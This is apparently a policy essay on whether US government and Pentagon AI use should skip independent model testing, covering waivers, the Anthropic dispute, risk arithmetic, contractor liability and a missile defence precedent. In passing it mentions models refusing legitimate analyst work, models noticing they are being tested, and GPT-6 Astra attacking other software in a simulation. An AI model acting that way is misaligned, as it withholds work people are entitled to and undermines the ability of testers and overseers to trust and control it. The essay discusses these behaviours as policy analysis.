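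The memorandum requires testing. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had until early October to send two White House officials standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. Standard methods would be an improvement if they stopped each office from designing its own weak test. But officials only have to publish them "where appropriate", and the agencies that write them are also among the main users of the models. The memorandum doesn't require an independent test.

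Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that the memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. A commander whose troops depend on a model has a strong reason to want it to work, and knows the mission better than a civilian tester. But the commander may not know which faults to look for, particularly those that appear only when someone attacks the model or it runs for many hours.

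### The January strategy and its waiver board

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already set a goal of having the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. His AI strategy of 9 January, published by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, requires officials to treat this as a primary criterion when they buy models. It gives the same status to benchmarks for "model objectivity" but names no equivalent criterion for safeguards or behaviour.

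The 30 days start at public release, which is reassuring because the Pentagon then benefits from any tests of the public version. The June memorandum aims to close a gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, which suggests that the government often gets new models late.

However, the Pentagon's 30-day target leaves little time to test how a model behaves in a military setting. UK AISI published its higher figure for GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks more than three weeks after the model's release. An office that met the target for Astra would have had only about a week to act on that figure.

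The strategy also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers". It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. Suppose a testing team wants six more weeks to examine a model that has started taking actions outside its instructions. If only department policy requires that testing, the project's leader can ask the board to waive it.

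Most rules specific to military AI seem to be department policy, so the board may have wide powers over them. It is less clear whether the board could set aside the senior review for autonomous weapons, since that review has its own waiver procedure. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, and no list of them appears to be public.

The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for instance by limiting how the government can use their models. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, but its head must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. On paper, the rules for documenting this exception are stricter than those for skipping a test.

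The strategy accepts these risks on the grounds that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". It also says that troops can't rely on models that are "months or years old". Newer models sometimes behave better, as GPT-6 Astra did in most of OpenAI's tests. But its intended successor did worse in some, and OpenAI shelved it. A rule that favours the newest model would apply whether that model behaves better or worse, so someone still has to test each one.

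None of this proves that the Pentagon has skipped any particular test of a frontier model. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks". This could mean faster and better-staffed testing rather than less testing, though the other evidence on the Pentagon's testing capacity makes that less likely.

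### How much the Pentagon's testers cover

The Pentagon has an office for independent testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It is part of the Pentagon but doesn't build or operate the weapons, so it is more independent than a project's own engineers.

In 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of projects that use a streamlined route for fielding new weapons. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such projects, according to a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth had cut the office's staff in 2025.

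These figures cover weapons of all kinds, so they don't show how many AI projects lacked independent oversight. The armed services may also have tested the other 95 or so projects themselves. But the figures suggest that the office couldn't easily take on every new model the Pentagon fields. It may have no role when the Pentagon buys access to a commercial chatbot for office work, because that isn't a weapons programme.

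Another GAO report, published in October 2026, looked at AI projects directly. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
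- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first result is partly good news, because a team that has identified a risk has at least looked for one. Most of the officials had also taken initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and the survey relied on officials' accounts of their own work and didn't focus on frontier models.

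The Pentagon's six 2021 principles stress verification and real-time monitoring, but they come from a memo and aren't binding. The team that helps staff apply them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, and GAO expected the vacancies to remain. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations, including one about staffing, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) concluded that government agencies should do more to collect and apply lessons from past AI purchases. Otherwise, an agency might buy a model with a fault that another office has already found.

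### Where the Pentagon's checks are strongest

The Pentagon's checks on cybersecurity look much stronger. *Accelerated Mission Software*, which took effect on 8 September 2026, sets rules for how staff use AI to write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it for security flaws before adding it to a project. A person must also approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety.

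For proprietary software, staff can use only AI services that have passed a formal cybersecurity approval process. Suppliers must let the department audit and monitor how staff use the service. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, so that the department can trace software written with any version later found to be faulty.

These protections are useful, and they continue after the Pentagon has bought the model. In some respects they go further than tests before public release, since CAISI and UK AISI don't review every line of code that a model later writes for a customer. They would also reduce the damage if a model put malicious code into the Pentagon's software.

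However, the rules mainly protect the Pentagon's data and code. A service could pass a cybersecurity review because it stores data safely and sends nothing to outsiders, but still give a user dangerous help with a biological weapon. It could also attack someone else's software, as GPT-6 Astra did in UK AISI's simulation. Someone has to test the model itself to find those faults.

### Commercial models for three million people

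In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its three million staff access to commercial AI models, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The January strategy aims to extend this access to all classification levels.

The number of users makes rare faults important. If every member of the Pentagon's staff used a model once a day and it made a serious mistake in one of every 100,000 uses, it would make about 30 a day. A short acceptance test would probably miss a fault that rare, so the department would have to rely on monitoring to catch it.

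The planned models include Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan to use Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. The paper dates from January, about four months before NIST announced CAISI's agreement to test xAI's models. The January strategy didn't make a CAISI evaluation a condition of use, though the Pentagon or an outside team may have tested Grok anyway.

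Grok is a public product that no federal law required anyone to test, so the Pentagon's plan didn't exempt it from anything. The larger risk comes from using it on a classified network, where a model may have access to secret documents and military software that no public user could give it. Public testers can't reproduce those conditions, so the Pentagon has to do that testing itself.

### Claude Gov and the right to set safeguards

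The Pentagon also has good reasons to want models that differ from the public versions. PJ Media's opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says court records describe Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. An analyst whose model refuses to read a violent message could miss a real threat. Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of this work.

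Anthropic says it tested Claude Gov as rigorously as its other models. A good test would have to check whether the model refuses legitimate work and whether it helps with requests it should refuse. Intelligence staff are well placed to notice refusals of legitimate work, because these interrupt their work every day. They have less reason to look for cases where the model helps when it should refuse, and an ordinary user might never notice them. An independent tester would therefore add most by looking for those cases.

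The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. It wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow it to use them, including Claude Gov, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The negotiations failed, and in February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems.

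Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The law behind it concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems, and the judge concluded that the Pentagon hadn't adequately justified applying it to Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

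The appeals court relied on a broader law that doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block authorised work. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate" in the law.

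The September ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It didn't ban Anthropic's products across the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it might seek further review, and the August ruling against the other designation remained in effect.

Neither ruling seems to have depended on a test. Anthropic had argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. Testers could check that claim, for instance by measuring how often a model mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle in poor light. But the appeals court only had to decide whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with lawful missions.

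The January strategy gives the Pentagon the same control over other suppliers. It required officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by early July. The Pentagon has a fair argument for this, because a private company isn't accountable to voters and a commander can't plan an operation around a tool that might refuse to work halfway through. But a lawful use can still be unsafe if the model isn't good enough at the task. "Any lawful use" terms make reliable testing more important, because the company can no longer rule out a dangerous use in its contract.

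Under the new terms, a company can drop a restriction from its contract without removing the refusals it trained into the model. But if the model refuses lawful tasks, the Pentagon will probably want a version without those refusals. The company's earlier safeguard tests would then be of little use for judging the new version, and the strategy doesn't require anyone to repeat them.

The June memorandum could also slow repairs. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a sudden change during an operation. OpenAI fixed the flaw that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but a supplier with a similar flaw in a military system might have to wait for approval unless its contract allowed urgent repairs.

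### When the collaboration is the test

Some joint work between AI companies and government is a form of testing. Anthropic and the Energy Department, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, have worked together on safeguards against nuclear misuse of Claude. A company can't do this well alone, because judging whether an answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing secrets that most AI engineers aren't allowed to see.

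The Energy Department is well placed to be independent in this work because it didn't build Claude and wants the safeguard to stop Claude from helping people build bombs. But it is also a potential customer for Anthropic's models, so it is less independent on whether one of its own laboratories should use Claude.

The June memorandum encourages more collaboration of this kind by directing the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to develop partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. A testing law should allow such work, because a nuclear specialist who tries to get dangerous answers from an unfinished model is reducing a risk. It should not also allow operational use, such as an analyst choosing targets with the same model, because that may create a risk.

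### Whether the Pentagon's checks are as strong

Outside tests of public models also have weaknesses. Testers get only short access, and some models detect that they are being tested. A fair comparison therefore looks at what the Pentagon and outside testers have each shown they can check for each risk.

| Risk | Outside tests of public models | Pentagon checks on public record |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | CAISI and UK AISI test for several | NSA measures cyber capabilities; other results may be secret |
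| Weak safeguards | Repeated attacks by CAISI and UK AISI | No published requirement for an independent attack |
| Unauthorised behaviour | UK AISI and Apollo Research have published results | Standard test methods due in October 2026; no published results |
| Insecure code and data | Limited checks | Formal approval, code review and monitoring |
| Failure in a military task | Very little | Operational tests, with independent oversight of only some fast-track projects |

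The Pentagon seems to be ahead on the last two rows and behind on the second and third. It might look better if its classified results were public, because the NSA has excellent hackers who may have attacked these models harder than any civilian team. But secrecy could equally hide poor tests or none at all, so it isn't a reason to assume the Pentagon's review is strong.

On the public record, the Pentagon has no review of a model's safeguards and behaviour as strong as the pre-release testing it would replace. Its rules require testing, but they let the department decide who does it and waive much of it. No public report appears to link a military accident to a missed test of a frontier model. This is only slightly reassuring, because the models are new to military work and many such accidents would be secret.

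It is also hard to say how much an outside test would have changed. When the Pentagon fields a commercial model a few weeks after its public release, outside testers may have already found the main flaws, so another general test would probably add little. An outside test would be much more useful for a model such as Claude Gov, whose refusals differ from the public version's. If the Pentagon had let a cleared team from CAISI attack Claude Gov before analysts used it, the team would probably have found some weaknesses, since UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It is much less certain that the Pentagon would have waited for Anthropic to fix them.

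## The arguments for and against an exemption

No senior official in the Trump administration appears to have publicly called for exempting all government work from testing. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* interprets the June order and memorandum as a turn towards caution, because they combine faster adoption with protections against models with undetected flaws. But officials have argued for speed, secrecy and military control in ways that would also support an exemption.

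### Urgency and foreign competition

Defense Secretary Hegseth argues most forcefully for speed. In his January strategy, he describes military AI as a race and tells staff to approach risk "as if we were at war". The June memorandum says America's competitors already use AI for military and intelligence work with little regard for human oversight.

Supporters of an exemption argue that delay is a safety risk. If a new model can find a flaw in a military network, the Pentagon needs to find that flaw before a hostile government does, and an extra month of testing gives that government another month to find it. Soldiers can die because a useful tool arrived late as well as because a tool failed.

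The best reply to the urgency argument is that few government uses are that urgent. A month's delay could be disastrous for a team defending a network under attack, but it hardly matters to an office that wants help with routine reports. The Department of War also expects the race to last "for the foreseeable future", so an exemption based on urgency would have no natural end. Urgency is an equally good reason to speed up testing by hiring more testers.

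The strategy may already push staff too far towards speed. Under the strategy, future funding will depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. A project's leaders therefore have a financial reason to field a model early. Poor mission results would eventually count against a faulty model, but only after the fault had done some damage.

### Secret missions and secret data

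Testing a model for a secret mission can reveal the mission. To learn how a model will behave inside an intelligence agency, a tester needs realistic requests and documents, which might show whom the agency is watching. A list of the model's weaknesses would also be valuable to a foreign spy. Justice Samuel Alito made a related argument about lawsuits in his dissent in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. He warned that Fluor, the contractor, could demand sensitive government documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime decisions.

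Secrecy only limits who can run a test, and CAISI already tests models in classified settings. Many tests of safeguards and behaviour also don't require knowledge of the mission. A tester can check whether a modified model helps with a biological weapon, or attacks computers outside its task, without knowing which agency ordered the model. The agency could then run the mission-specific tests itself. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to exclude testers without security clearances and to classify some results, but not to skip independent testing.

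### The government's expertise and accountability

The June memorandum makes the chain of command accountable for AI. It bases public trust in the military on that chain because the chain runs from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Outside testers don't answer to voters, and they may know less about hacking than the NSA does. They also can't weigh a model's faults against an operation's needs as well as the commander can.

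Other officials have made similar claims about the government's authority. Nextgov/FCW's *White House weighs reining in contractors' control over how agencies use AI* (2026) describes draft policy language asserting that the government can decide how it uses the technology it buys. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), a White House office also discussed requiring the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government. Under that plan, the Pentagon could independently test a model used by a city, but not the models it uses itself.

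However, a commander can have the authority to decide without having good evidence about the model. An outside test could provide that evidence without disrupting the chain of command. Accountability also tends to come after the harm and doesn't undo it, and the commander may not have known that the model had a fault. Outsiders can't use the memorandum to force an agency to test, either, because it says, like most presidential directives, that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

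### Trained users on closed networks

Some tests designed for public release would measure risks that are much smaller inside an intelligence agency. A public chatbot has to withstand misuse by anonymous criminals, whereas an agency's analysts have security clearances and the agency can record every request they make. A network without an internet connection also makes it harder for a model to attack outsiders.

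No prominent official seems to have made this argument in full, but the June memorandum supports part of it by ordering a training curriculum for national security staff. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) similarly argues that open-weight models differ from closed ones in their lifecycles and security, so a single checkpoint for both would add paperwork without protecting people equally.

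Having few users and a closed network is a good reason to give government models different tests. An agency with a few cleared users may need less testing of whether strangers can jailbreak its model. But it needs more testing of what the model does with secret files and powerful tools, because a closed network doesn't protect the files inside it from the model. Networks meant to be closed are also sometimes open, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed. And GenAI.mil has three million potential users, so the claim about few users doesn't apply to it.

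### The risk of using older models

If only government has to wait for a test, a foreign spy could subscribe to the newest public model while American analysts use the previous one. If a developer released a new model every four months and the government took two months to test each one, agencies would be a model behind half the time. If the older model also had worse faults, the wait would make agencies less safe. Hegseth's goal of "AI model parity" and the memorandum's instruction to close the gap with the public both reflect this concern.

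Agencies can shorten the wait without skipping the test. If outsiders have already tested the standard version of a model, an agency that buys it needs to test only what is different, such as the model's tools and its access to secret data. If the agency wants a modified version, testers can start during the early access that the June order allows before public release.

Testing may not cause most of the delay. Hegseth's strategy also lists contracting, hiring, data sharing and cybersecurity approvals as obstacles. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published figures on how long each of these takes, so it is hard to know how much time an exemption would save.

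### High stakes and a customer that tests its own purchase

Opponents of an exemption point out that governments use AI for some of its most dangerous tasks. A faulty military system could do more harm than a public chatbot that gives someone bad advice, because it could help kill the wrong people or start a cyberattack that nobody ordered. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety have "immense public consequence" and that officials should explain them publicly.

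Defenders of an exemption can reply that high stakes also make delay more harmful, and that knowing who the customer is doesn't reliably show how high the stakes are. An army payroll office has less dangerous work than a company running a power grid, which usually isn't part of the government. A rule based on what the model will do would target dangerous work more accurately. This is a reasonable objection to extra tests for all government work, but it doesn't justify exempting the government work that is dangerous.

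A second argument against an exemption is that a customer shouldn't judge its own purchase. Once an agency has announced a new model and trained its staff to use it, its reviewers will find it awkward to fail that model. The Federation of American Scientists objects on similar grounds to the White House order, which lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. The federation argues that this leaves no outsider with the right expertise to catch mistakes. Representative Lori Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

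The best reply is that customers such as military commanders have a strong interest in finding faults because they suffer from them, whereas a developer wants to make a sale. Civilian testers aren't necessarily neutral either, as the White House's influence over CAISI suggests.

But a customer is mainly motivated to catch faults that hurt the customer. If a model secretly attacks a private company's software to complete a task for an agency, the agency may notice only that the task succeeded. Independent testing is especially valuable for faults like this, which harm other people.

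### Hidden faults, relabelled work and lost data

Researchers, journalists and customers keep finding faults in public products after release, but few of them will see a classified system. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told The Morning Dispatch (*The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*) that the public wouldn't know if governments were using models with harmful capabilities. People who disagree about regulation share the worry about secrecy. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who expects the closed process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policies.

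Defenders of secrecy can answer that inspectors with security clearances and congressional committees can correct an agency in private, and that publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. Ending an exemption also might not inform the public, because the results of independent tests could be secret too. Critics who want public scrutiny therefore need to require public reporting as well as testing.

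Companies might also relabel ordinary work as government work. If a law exempted any model "built with" a federal agency, a company could sign a small research agreement with a national laboratory, give the same model to a dozen defence contractors for their own engineering, and claim that the exemption covered all of that use. There is no public evidence that an AI company has done this, and companies have little reason to try while testing is voluntary. But vague terms would make relabelling easier, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the White House order contains no criteria for choosing a "trusted partner".

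Careful drafting could prevent most relabelling. The exemption could cover only the copy an agency runs and end as soon as anyone else uses the model. A company that wanted to sell the model to the public would have to get it tested anyway.

The remaining concern is that an exemption could weaken future tests, because testers learn from the models they examine. If the most capable models went only to government and skipped outside tests, CAISI and UK AISI would have to design their next tests around weaker models. Those tests might then be too easy for models released to the public later that were as capable as the exempt ones.

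This loss is probably small today, since most models that agencies use seem to be closely related to public ones. Agencies could also share their results with testers in confidence. The June memorandum orders national security agencies to set up exchanges of AI data and models, but gives the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, no role in them.

### When the added risk outweighs the delay

A simple model helps to show how these arguments fit together. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

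Suppose a new AI model has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, meaning one that will cause major harm unless someone finds it before use. If the developer's tests miss 40% of such faults, there is a 2% chance that one remains. An independent test that misses half of the remaining faults would cut that chance to 1%, while an agency review that misses 80% of them would cut it to 1.6%. An exemption that replaces the independent test with the agency review would therefore add 0.6 percentage points to the risk.

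The exemption saves the cost of delay but adds 0.006 times the harm a fault would do, so it is worthwhile only if that harm is less than about 167 (1 ÷ 0.006) times the cost of delay. If waiting a month would cost an agency $1 million, the exemption would be worthwhile only if a serious fault would do less than about $167 million of damage. If the agency were under attack and waiting would cost $100 million, the threshold would rise to about $16.7 billion.

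The case for an exemption depends partly on how much damage a faulty model could do. An exemption could make sense for a tool that drafts routine letters, because even a serious fault would do limited damage. It would make much less sense for an agent that can attack other people's computers, unless the need was extremely urgent.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the substitute review:

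| Remaining faults that the substitute misses | Chance that a fault remains | Risk added by the exemption | Break-even harm, as a multiple of the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 0.020 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.006 | 167 |
| 60% | 0.012 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 50% | 0.010 | 0 | No limit |
| 40% | 0.008 | −0.002 | No limit; the exemption reduces risk |

An exemption saves time and adds no risk if the substitute review is as good as the independent test. The Pentagon could therefore make a strong case for an exemption by showing that its reviewers find as many faults as independent testers do.

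The added risk also depends on whether the agency uses a modified model. Suppose it orders a version with fewer refusals, and the developer's tests, designed for the public version, miss 80% of the faults in the new one. The chance that a fault remains would double to 0.04, the exemption would add 0.012 to the risk, and the break-even multiple would fall to about 83. But if the agency buys a standard version that outsiders have already tested, an exemption would add almost no risk.

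The calculation so far assumes that someone fixes every fault that a test finds. Suppose instead that an agency fixes everything its own reviewers find but only half of what outsiders report. The independent test would then remove 0.005 of the risk and the substitute review 0.004. The difference would be only 0.001, and the break-even multiple would rise to 1,000, so an independent test has much less value if the agency can easily ignore the findings.

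The calculation also gives equal weight to a sure loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. A government might reasonably pay more to avoid the second, particularly if the harm would include deaths.

### Liability as a backstop

The people who decide to skip a test may not bear the harm if something goes wrong. Lawsuits can partly correct this, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to test even when no rule requires it. But a legal rule called the government contractor defence can protect the company from those lawsuits.

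The defence in its modern form comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but couldn't escape from the aircraft and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the manufacturer, partly because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure would hold it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

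By five votes to four, the Court held that state law can't make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

The Court reasoned that contractors facing such lawsuits would either refuse to build what the government wanted or charge more for it. It sent the case back to the appeals court to clarify how it had applied the defence. A service member's family can rarely sue the government instead, because federal law generally bars claims over injuries suffered in the course of military service.

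The Court emphasised the defence's limits in the Hencely case in April 2026. Winston Hencely, a soldier, was injured when a Taliban operative employed by a Fluor subcontractor set off a bomb at Bagram Airfield. He accused Fluor of failing to supervise the operative. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, the Court had to decide whether to extend Boyle to conduct that breached a contractor's contract and violated military orders. The Court refused by six votes to three. It said the Boyle defence generally wouldn't cover a stock product, or a defect that the government's specifications didn't address.

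A developer that sold an agency an ordinary commercial chatbot probably couldn't use the government contractor defence. A government version such as Claude Gov is harder to classify. If an agency specified precisely which requests the model must not refuse, and answering one of them caused harm, the developer could argue that the government had chosen the design. That argument would be weaker if the model attacked a hospital's network without instructions, because nobody would have specified that behaviour. No court appears to have applied the defence to a frontier model, and the requirement for "reasonably precise specifications" is easier to apply to a helicopter's escape hatch than to behaviour that a model learns in training.

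The third condition requires a supplier to disclose only the dangers it knows about, and a developer that tests less will know about fewer. In the worst case, an exemption would let the developer skip a test that could have found a fault, and the defence would then protect it from damages, so it could have less reason to look for the fault itself. Even when the defence doesn't apply, a victim might struggle to prove a case that depends on classified evidence.

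Congress could narrow the contractor defence for AI developers. It has legislated on contractors' liability before, when it gave those in the atomic weapons testing programme express protection from some lawsuits. For example, it could let a developer use the defence only if an independent team had tested the version that the agency received. Developers would then have a financial reason to ask for the test, even if the agency was in a hurry.

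### Cleared testers, parallel testing and temporary waivers

Governments also have options between requiring a full independent test before use and exempting their work altogether. Independent testers with security clearances are the best answer to the secrecy argument. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments under the White House order. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions. The centres could also test modified models before agencies use them.

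The proposal would work less well when the Pentagon is the customer, because the centres it would use already have Pentagon contracts. In those cases, another department could choose and pay the testers. Outside checks have some support in both parties. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser who now also advises Anthropic, jointly called for mandatory third-party audits of developers' safety claims. But using cleared testers doesn't remove the delay, and the federation accepts that its proposal would add time and cost.

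Testing in parallel with deployment saves that time. The agency starts using a model after its own review, while independent testing continues. CAISI's agreements already allow tests after deployment.

In the simple model, suppose the independent test takes 30 days, the agency will use the AI model for a year, and a fault is equally likely to cause harm on any day. With parallel testing, the agency would face the extra risk of 0.006 for only 30 of 365 days, reducing it to about 0.0005. The break-even multiple would rise from 167 to about 2,000, so parallel testing would be worthwhile in many cases where a complete exemption wouldn't.

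That figure is optimistic because it assumes the agency stops or repairs the model as soon as testers find a fault. An agency that has come to rely on the model might hesitate. Some irreversible harm could also happen on the first day. During the test, the agency should therefore use the model only for work that people can check and reverse, and keep it away from weapons and outside networks.

Time-limited waivers are better for emergencies when even those restrictions would be too strict. A possible template is the June memorandum's one-year exception for contractors, which the head of an agency must personally report to the White House, though not to Congress.

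A testing waiver could likewise have a deadline and make an official personally responsible, but it could also go to the congressional committees that oversee the agency. It should name the AI model, the task, the missing test and the substitute review. A year would be too long for models that developers replace every few months, so 30 or 60 days seems more sensible. The main risk is that officials would keep renewing waivers and legislators would stop reading them. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing one renewal and then requiring a completed test.

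Agencies could combine all three options. For example, an agency under cyberattack could get a 30-day waiver and use a new model to search its own network for flaws, while cleared testers began testing the model the same day. Another office that wanted the model for routine reports would have to wait for the test. If the testers found a serious fault after two weeks, the first agency would have to stop using the model, or the agency's head would have to accept the risk in writing and tell Congress why.

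## Missile defence fielded before it was tested

The Pentagon has tried putting a system into service before fully testing it. In 2004 it began installing interceptors in Alaska for Ground-based Midcourse Defense, a system meant to shoot down long-range missiles, although nobody had yet flown the finished design. Public records now show much of the benefits and drawbacks of starting early.

### The rule and the office behind it

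Factories usually build a new weapon in small numbers before they produce it at full speed. Under Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme can't go beyond this "low-rate initial production" until it has completed an operational test. The law defines that as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable, and excludes tests based only on computer simulations.

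While engineers design a weapon, they run developmental tests under controlled conditions so that they can trace the cause of a failure. An operational test later puts the weapon and its crew in harder, unscripted conditions, which can expose faults that the developmental tests missed.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has to approve the test plan in writing. The director then tells the defence secretary and Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works. The contractor's employees can't help conduct the test unless they would also support the weapon in combat.

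Congress created the director's office in 1983, six years before it passed this rule. Until then, the officials who bought weapons had also overseen the tests, and GAO later wrote that these conflicts of interest had led to inadequate testing and to new weapons that performed poorly. In 1989, GAO testified in *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* that decision-makers gave test results too little weight, partly because of a programme's national priority and the threat it was meant to meet. Reports to Congress also left out some test results and weaknesses.

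The reform had support on the right. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation paper by Foelber and Hamm, called it long overdue. Pentagon leaders and the defence industry objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* The office has faced pressure since then, including Hegseth's cut to its staff in 2025.

The rule limits how many weapons the Pentagon can produce, but it doesn't prevent the Pentagon from using the first few. Since 2006 the director has had to report as soon as practicable when the Pentagon puts a major weapon into use early, but the report doesn't stop the weapon's use.

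### What the Pentagon set aside in 2002

On 2 January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld renamed the Pentagon's missile defence organisation the Missile Defense Agency and freed it from much of the normal process. His memo, reproduced in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Missile Defense Roles and Responsibilities* (2022), made three changes that affected testing:

- It cancelled the armed services' existing requirements for missile defence systems and exempted the programme from the usual process for setting new ones.
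- It put off operational testing until the agency was ready to hand part of the system over to the Army, Navy or Air Force.
- It allowed the defence secretary to deploy test equipment in an emergency.

The first change mattered because military leaders would normally have set the performance the system had to reach before deployment. Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told Rumsfeld that setting such a requirement worked for a single weapon such as the F-22 fighter but was less suitable for a network of radars, interceptors and software. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, opposed the change. Congress had also warned the Pentagon in December 2001 against limiting oversight by its operational testers, according to the Arms Control Association's *BMDO Renamed 'Missile Defense Agency'*.

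GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) explains how the agency could field the system without triggering the operational-test law, which Rumsfeld neither waived nor needed to waive. The law applied when a programme moved to full-rate production, and Rumsfeld's own rule applied when a military service took over the system. The agency planned to install interceptors while it still classed the whole system as research and development, so neither requirement would apply. GAO noted that a decision on full-rate production might never come.

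In *Reorganization of the Missile Defense Program*, the agency's director, Kadish (2002), told senators that other checks would replace the old ones. A council chaired by the deputy defence secretary would decide whether to field parts of the system, advised by a group of senior officials that included a representative of the test office. Kadish argued that this was closer supervision than usual, because an ordinary programme could go years between reviews. He also promised to meet every legal requirement for operational testing.

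These bodies served as a substitute review. They could stop work that was going badly, and Kadish pointed out that the Pentagon had recently cancelled a naval missile defence programme. But they relied on tests that the agency designed and ran itself. The test office could still comment on the agency's plans and send Congress an annual assessment, but it had no operational test to evaluate.

### The first interceptors

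On 17 December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to field a first set of missile defences in 2004. Six days earlier, an interceptor had missed its target in a test because its kill vehicle failed to separate from the booster rocket, according to a list of tests by the blog Mostly Missile Defense (2013). The kill vehicle finds an enemy warhead in space and destroys it by crashing into it.

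By April 2004 the system had hit its target in five of eight attempts. GAO credited the agency with these hits but described the tests as repetitive and scripted. In one, for example, the agency repeated the previous test and added two small balloon decoys. The agency had not flown any part of the system in the form it was about to field, and it did not plan to include a critical radar in a flight test before the system went on alert. GAO concluded that the system's effectiveness would be "largely unproven".

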